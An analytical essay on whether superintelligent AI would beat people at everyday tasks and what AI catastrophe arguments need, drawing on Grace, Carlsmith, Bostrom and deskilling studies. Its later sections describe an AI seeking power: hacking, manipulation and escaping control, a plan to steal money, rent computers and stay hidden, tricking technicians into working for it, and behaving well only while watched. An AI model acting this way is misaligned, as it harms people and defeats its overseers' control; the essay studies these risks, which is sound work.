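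Useful weather forecasts may be possible more than two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting conditions in GraphCast, an AI weather model, to make its forecasts for 2020 fit the weather that followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and some skill lasted beyond 30 days. So there are starting conditions that lead to good long forecasts, but Vonich and Hakim needed the later weather to find them. In a second AI model, the same starting conditions reduced errors by only 21%, which suggests that some of the adjustments had compensated for GraphCast's flaws.

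Some of AI models' accuracy also seems to come from ignoring detail. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared four versions of Pangu-Weather. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The version with one-hour steps gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days, but its small errors grew much more like those in physics-based models. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found that four other recent models also failed to reproduce the rapid early growth of tiny errors. Slow error growth inside an AI model is therefore weak evidence that the atmosphere itself is easier to predict.

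A limit on prediction may not matter much to someone planning a garden party three weeks from now. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay pointed out that people also deal with the weather by preparing for whatever comes. Another suggested asking a superintelligence for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. For the party, it might hire a marquee. Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour unpredictable too, but a parent who can't predict when a child will have a tantrum can still bring a snack.

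### Contests

Grace expects a lot of headroom in contests, because any advantage over an opponent can be enough to win. If two people bid for the same second-hand pram in an online auction, the one who bids a penny more gets it. A system slightly better than people at judging the other bidder might win repeatedly.

A better assistant would not create any more prams. If every family bidding for a pram has an equally good assistant, still only one of them gets it. Grace imagines the same thing in court, where incredible virtual prosecutors and defence lawyers face each other and nothing much changes.

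A task's ceiling also depends on what the players may do. Yudkowsky notes that a superintelligence that badly wanted to win a real game of tic-tac-toe might sabotage its opponent. For instance, it could distract a careful player into making a mistake.

### When ability counts against the performer

Being more capable can make someone a worse choice for a job. In *When will AI surpass us at being limited?*, Grace (2026) argues that people trust one another partly because of what the other person cannot do. A promise is worth more from someone who can't bring himself to break it. Most people's faces show some of what they feel, and someone who can fully control their expression tends to frighten others. People also find it hard to change their character, so a friend who has been kind for five years will probably stay kind. A more versatile creature could pretend to be kind for five years and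 then stop.

Her other reason is that people with limited abilities can do less damage. She points out that a child who can't pick locks or start fires is easier to babysit. Parents may also prefer a teenage babysitter who couldn't get into their bank account to a system that could. Grace argues that an extremely capable AI might be a less desirable accountant than a human if the client can be sure that the human, but not the AI, is unable to hack their accounts.

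Suppose an AI bookkeeper would save a family £300 a year more than a human one. If there is a 1% chance each year that it will empty their £50,000 savings account, the expected loss is £500 a year. The family should choose the human, assuming he poses no such risk. The AI is the better choice only if the chance is below 0.6%. In her 2022 essay, Grace adds that this uncertainty does harm even if the system is perfectly honest, because the family cannot know that it is.

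One reply is that somebody could build a trustworthy system and prove that it can be trusted. In some ways this should be easier with a machine than with a person. A bank could let an AI bookkeeper read a family's accounts but not move money. The bookkeeper's makers could record everything it does and test thousands of copies in situations where stealing would be easy, which nobody can do with a human accountant.

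To be 95% confident from experience alone that the yearly risk of theft is below 0.6%, the makers would need about 500 years of service without a theft, perhaps from 500 copies working for a year each. Even that would not be enough if the system behaved well only while it was watched or while there was little to steal, so the makers would also need some way to check why it behaves well. The bank's restrictions would also have to hold against a system much better at breaking into computers than the people who wrote those restrictions.

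A less capable system may be the easier solution. A family might be better off with a bookkeeping program that can only add up receipts. A superintelligence could write such a program, but the family would then have to trust that it had not hidden anything in the code.

### Tasks that depend on who does them

If a father promises his daughter that he will come to her school play, only he can keep that promise. A superintelligence could be far better than he is at everything that gets him there, such as clearing his diary, booking the train and reminding him to leave on time. But a robot in his seat would not keep his promise, even if it saw better, remembered every line and clapped at the right moments.

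A parent's attention is similar. A girl who shouts "Watch me!" before a cartwheel wants her mother to watch. A camera would record the cartwheel more accurately, and a system could give her much better advice on where to put her hands. If she wants to improve, the advice may help her more than her mother's applause, but it is no substitute if she wants her mother to see the cartwheel.

One way to recognise these tasks is to ask whether people would object to learning who had really done them. A woman will probably not mind learning that a machine ironed her shirt, but she may mind very much if she learns that one wrote her husband's anniversary letter, even if the letter was better than anything he could have written.

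It is less clear whether more ability helps with choices of personal taste. A system that knows a man's habits might pick a lamp he will like more than the one he would have chosen, which helps if he only wants a lamp he likes. But if he wants his living room to reflect his own choices, he may prefer to pick the lamp himself, even if he ends up with a worse one.

In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom asks what people would still have reason to do in a "solved world", where machines could do all practical work better than humans. He thinks the problem extends beyond paid jobs, because much of what people do in their free time also has a practical purpose. His examples include shopping, exercise, learning and bringing up children. Someone who runs mainly to stay healthy would have less reason to run if a pill had the same effect.

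Bostrom still finds several reasons for people to be active. They can do things for their own sake, as many already do when they sing or swim. They can set goals that they must reach by their own efforts, as players do in games. A knitter who wants to knit a jumper herself gains nothing from a machine that makes a better one. People can also give one another a purpose. If a grandmother wants her grandson to cook her birthday dinner himself, only he can give her what she wants.

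Bostrom assumes that people would be no better than machines at singing, knitting or cooking, and asks what would be worth doing anyway. These activities are therefore not evidence that people would outperform machines.

### No better, not preferred, or no agreed meaning

One kind of exception to the claim about everyday tasks is a task that people already do as well as it can be done. Suppose a superintelligent system helps to run a six-year-old's birthday party. Her uncle can already light all six candles without burning anyone, so a system with more ability would not light them any better.

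The system also drives the guests home more safely than any parent could, but some parents still prefer a neighbour they know. They might change their minds after a year of safe journeys, even if the system had not improved.

Finally, the system has to decide how lively the party should be. The girl's mother wants a calm afternoon that nobody leaves in tears, while her father wants the children to run wild and remember it for years. A superintelligence could probably give either parent a better party than they could organise themselves, and it might find a plan that pleases both. If it can't, more intelligence won't settle which party is better, because the parents disagree about what makes a party good.

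## What arguments about catastrophic risk need from the claim

Arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe often take one of two forms. In the conflict argument, an AI system takes power against people's wishes. In the hand-over argument, people give more and more decisions to AI systems until they no longer control what happens. Both require AI to be very good at some things, but neither requires it to be better than people at everything, or at housework in particular.

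### Tasks that bring power

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the conflict argument as six claims, all of which would have to come true by 2070.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable at certain tasks, make plans, and understand what gaining power would do for those plans.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them.
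3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way and cause enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

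In April 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of all this at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

The ability Carlsmith requires in step 1 is narrower than superintelligence. The system has to outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. Many smaller systems working together would also count. He writes that the danger does not depend on superintelligence or AGI, and that a system does not have to beat people at every task that matters in a struggle for power.

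Bostrom made a similar list of abilities in his 2014 book and called them "superpowers". *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises what each would be good for.

| Carlsmith's tasks | Bostrom's superpowers | Use to a system that wants power |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific research, engineering | Technology research | Building weapons and surveillance |
| Business, military and political strategy | Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
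| Hacking | Hacking | Stealing money and computers, escaping control |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Social manipulation | Winning support, escaping control |
| – | Economic productivity | Making money |
| – | Intelligence amplification | Making itself more capable |

Bostrom's list of superpowers is short, but an ability qualifies only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. Carlsmith deliberately chose a lower standard, and accepts that some systems could meet it without being much of a threat. For example, a system that beats the best individual strategist may still lose to a government with thousands of strategists and its own AI systems.

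Cooking, tidying and childcare appear on neither list. A system that cooks badly could still break into a bank, just as a general who can't cook can still win a war. The system's bad cooking would protect people only if it were a sign of some weakness that matters in a conflict. Current AI systems are so uneven that failure at one task is a poor guide to their other abilities. The system might also remove the weakness. Bostrom gives the example of an AI that uses its skill at AI research to give itself social skills.

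### When a weakness could protect people

A general who can't cook still needs someone to cook for him. Similarly, a gap in a system's abilities can protect people if the system's plan depends on the missing skill and the system has no way around the gap.

Suppose a system's plan requires it to steal money, rent computers, hire technicians and stay hidden. It would succeed at each of the first two steps 95% of the time and at hiring 90% of the time, but it would stay hidden only 20% of the time because it is bad at sounding like a human boss on the phone. If the steps are independent, the whole plan works about 16% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.2). Talking convincingly on the phone is an everyday skill, and lacking it makes this plan likely to fail. However, Carlsmith points out that strategically sophisticated systems are less likely to attempt things that will probably fail. The weakness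 may only make the system wait until it has learned to sound like a boss.

Physical work is probably the most important gap. AI systems run on computers that need electricity, cooling and repairs, and people still do most of the work of providing them. If robots remain as clumsy at this work as they are at household tasks, a system that got rid of its human workers would soon stop running. Carlsmith expects automated factories, laboratories and vehicles to be much easier for a power-seeking system to control than ones that need human labour, so the danger grows as people automate more of them.

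A system could need human workers without needing their consent. Carlsmith lists several ways a system might get people to work for it, including payment, promises, persuasion and threats. A technician who gets a work order for a broken cooling pump, and is paid on time, may not know that an AI sent the order. Workers could use the system's dependence on them only if they found out whom they were working for and enough of them refused.

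People can also respond to a system that is strong in one area by changing the rules there. In the discussion below the reading guide, one reader worries about an AI that only trades shares and ends up with trillions of dollars. Another replies that the world would shut the stock markets before letting that happen, and make buyers sign for shares in person, on paper. That would work against a system that could only trade, but much less well against one that had already used the money to buy factories or hire lobbyists.

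### Is intelligence what makes people powerful?

The conflict argument often starts from the premise that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent. Grace thinks this is mostly wrong. She argues that people are powerful because they share discoveries, accumulate them over generations and cooperate in huge numbers. Without this accumulated knowledge, she writes, human-level intelligence gets you "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". Carlsmith similarly concedes in a footnote that a single human without education or help would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

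Her best example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of the century, working on it. Grace concludes that nobody should expect a system somewhat smarter than one person to produce better weapons than a whole society can. If such a system did the work of ten people, it would have added 0.01% to the project's workforce.

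The reading guide quotes a related objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom emphasises that a fairly small increase in brain size made humans vastly more powerful. Davis replies that a much larger increase came earlier in evolution and had no such effect. A supercomputer might therefore be cleverer than us without ruling us, just as elephants are cleverer than mice but do not rule them.

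These objections are strong against a single system slightly cleverer than a person, but weaker against large numbers of systems. Ten thousand copies that each did the work of ten people would have doubled the Manhattan Project's workforce. Carlsmith suggests that copies of one system may share information and coordinate much better than human groups do. Grace herself guesses that AI systems will easily beat people at absorbing humanity's written knowledge and at coordinating. She therefore guesses that AI is at least as likely to outperform humans on her account as on the usual one.

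She also allows an exception for work that depends on a few exceptional minds. If the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but not 10, the first system to solve a 10 is only slightly better than they are, yet it has surpassed all of humanity. Building a bomb is different because most of the work involves tasks that many people can do.

Grace's objection does change which facts matter. A very clever system might have no legal rights, money or position of authority. If its owners collect whatever it earns, its work makes them more powerful but not the system. It may also lack knowledge that people pick up by living among others, such as unwritten customs. Some of this is the same local knowledge that helps a father shop for his mother-in-law, but knowing which valve in a factory sticks in cold weather could matter far more than knowing what someone likes to eat.

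### Giving decisions away

The hand-over argument doesn't need a system that wants power, at least at the start. The AI Impacts version has five steps.

1. AI systems become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People give them most decisions where competence matters.
3. The systems take other decisions by manipulating situations.
4. People therefore lose control of the future.
5. The future is then bad by human values.

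The argument can rely on a much weaker claim than that AI will be better at everything, although step 1 sounds close to that. AI Impacts allows AI to be superior in cost or speed instead of quality. A town council might let an AI decide planning applications because it takes a minute and a planning officer takes six weeks, even if the officer's decisions are slightly better. The AI only has to be the better option overall, so it could be given all the decisions even if people would make some of them better.

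"Most decisions" also need not include everyday household ones. A family could go on deciding its own meals and bedtimes while AI systems decided how much food reached the shops. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom AI Impacts quotes, worries about machines doing nearly all productive work, including management, investment and the design of new machines. Control of the future depends far more on decisions like these than on household decisions.

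The argument is probably weakest between steps 2 and 4. People can delegate a decision without losing control of it, because they can still set the goal. As AI Impacts points out in its counterargument, people already own software far superior to themselves without generally losing power to it. For example, a driver who follows a route planner at every turning still chooses the destination.

Grace makes a similar point about companies. They pursue goals that differ from what most people want, and they can do far more than any individual. People still manage to live with them, and few think that companies in general will end human civilisation. But companies consist of people, who can object, resign or go to the police. Carlsmith notes that human abilities and values constrain companies in ways that would not apply to an organisation made up entirely of AI systems.

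The comparison with existing software also works best for decisions whose results are easy to judge. A driver, for example, knows whether she has arrived. AI Impacts quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who imagines an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and has no adult he can trust. He has to hire someone to run it until he grows up. He can interview candidates, give them trial work and read their references, but this doesn't help him much, because a crook who is cleverer than he is can pass every test. If people depended on AI for investment or defence, they might be closer to the boy's position than to the driver's.

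Step 5 has critics too. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, because the systems could become wiser, kinder and faster than human leaders. The author would first require strong evidence that the systems are not hiding other aims. The systems would also need to have stable preferences, be good at moral philosophy and remain willing to change their minds. They would have to prove themselves on less important decisions, such as running a company, and spend a period advising people before taking over.

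It is unclear who would enforce these conditions if the hand-over happened one convenient decision at a time. Bentham's Bulldog expects that even a gradual hand-over would include some distinct choices, such as whether to give AI control of the legal system, and that people could stop and check at those points. The essay also compares the hand-over to representative democracy, in which voters give their power to others. But voters can dismiss their representatives at the next election. People's ability to dismiss AI systems would depend partly on whether they could still do the work themselves.

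### Can people take a task back?

Harari remarks that people who follow Google Maps no longer know their own city, which suggests that people may lose skills when they rely on tools. Researchers have tested this most directly in navigation and a medical procedure.

*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) reports tests of 50 regular drivers aged 19 to 35 in Montreal. In one task, the drivers explored a virtual maze in which twelve paths led off a central platform, surrounded by mountains, trees and other landmarks. They saw the paths in pairs and learned which path in each pair led to an object. The researchers then changed the pairs. Drivers who had learned where an object lay in relation to the landmarks could still find it, but those who had learned a rule such as "turn left when I see the pyramids" tended to go wrong.

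Drivers who had used GPS for more hours in their lives did slightly worse on the first test after the change. The correlation was −0.22, so GPS use accounted for only about 5% of the variation in scores. In a second maze, heavier users also noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps, but they learned both mazes about as quickly as everyone else.

Thirteen of the drivers came back about three years later. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on one test, with a correlation of −0.68. With so few people, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.91 to −0.10. When the researchers combined that test with a similar one, the correlation shrank to −0.15 and might well have been zero.

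People with a poor sense of direction may simply use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot thought this unlikely, because the heavy users did not rate their sense of direction any lower than the others did. But the drivers' ratings did not predict well how they did in the mazes, so this is weak evidence. *How is GPS used?*, a 2024 paper, reviews other studies in which people who depended more on GPS were worse at learning the layout of new places and more anxious about finding their way. This may be because they don't practise, but some may depend on GPS because they were already anxious about getting lost.

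The medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues examined records from four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software and in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

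The study covered 1,443 unaided procedures by 19 experienced doctors. The fall was probably not due to chance alone, though its true size could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so AI may not have been the cause. For example, patients in the later months may have been healthier, or the doctors may have been busier. The review found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

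A later trial did not find the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

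| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more with AI. They seemed to keep part of this gain afterwards, but that part disappears almost entirely once the researchers adjust for differences between the doctors, who did not all do the same share of the procedures in each phase. So these doctors did not lose skill, but it is not clear that they learned anything lasting from the software.

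This is weaker evidence against skill loss than it appears. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the results fit anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, so they don't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The experienced doctors also found no more with AI than without it. If they mostly ignored the software, they had little chance to become dependent on it.

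The two studies can also both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. If so, people who had learned a task before machines took it over might be able to take it back. All 13 Norwegian doctors had done at least a hundred colonoscopies before the trial began. Doctors who trained with AI from their first day might have no earlier skill to recover.

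None of these studies tests whether a whole society could take back decisions from AI. A country that stopped using AI to run its electricity grid would need enough people who understood the grid, and equipment they could operate by hand. It would also have to accept more power cuts while they relearned the work. People might be able to do all this and still decide it wasn't worth the trouble.

### Better systems and unchecked mistakes

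People can also come to harm under a system that doesn't seek power and makes fewer mistakes than they do. Suppose a pharmacist makes ten serious errors in 10,000 prescriptions, and a colleague who checks them catches nine, so one reaches a patient. The pharmacy then installs a system that makes only four errors in 10,000. The staff stop checking because it is so reliable, and all four errors reach patients. The pharmacy has become more dangerous even though the system is much better than the pharmacist.

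Starting to check again might not be enough. To get back to one error, the checker would have to catch three of the four, and someone who is out of practice might catch only two. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, a 2026 review, warns of "automation bias", in which doctors defer to an AI even when their own judgement is more accurate. It also describes the opposite problem, in which doctors who have seen an AI make mistakes become reluctant to use its advice at all.

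Errors in a pharmacy harm one patient at a time, which is terrible but not a catastrophe in Carlsmith's sense. The danger is greater when the same system makes decisions everywhere. Suppose 1,000 pharmacies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a day on which they get most prescriptions wrong. If their failures are independent, about one pharmacy a year has such a day, and practically never will all of them have it at once. If they all switch to one system that is ten times safer but fails everywhere at the same time, the average falls to one pharmacy failure every ten years. But each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all 1,000 fail together, leaving patients with no properly working pharmacy nearby.

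The same reasoning applies to electricity, food supplies and military early warning, where a simultaneous failure could kill far more people. In these areas, a system can do better than humans on average and still have a worse worst case, which the average would not show.

This risk persists as systems improve, because every improvement gives people a better reason to stop checking. If a system is better than people at nearly everything, its remaining mistakes may be ones that a person who was still checking would easily notice. For example, a pharmacist reading the label would immediately spot a dose written in milligrams that should have been in micrograms.
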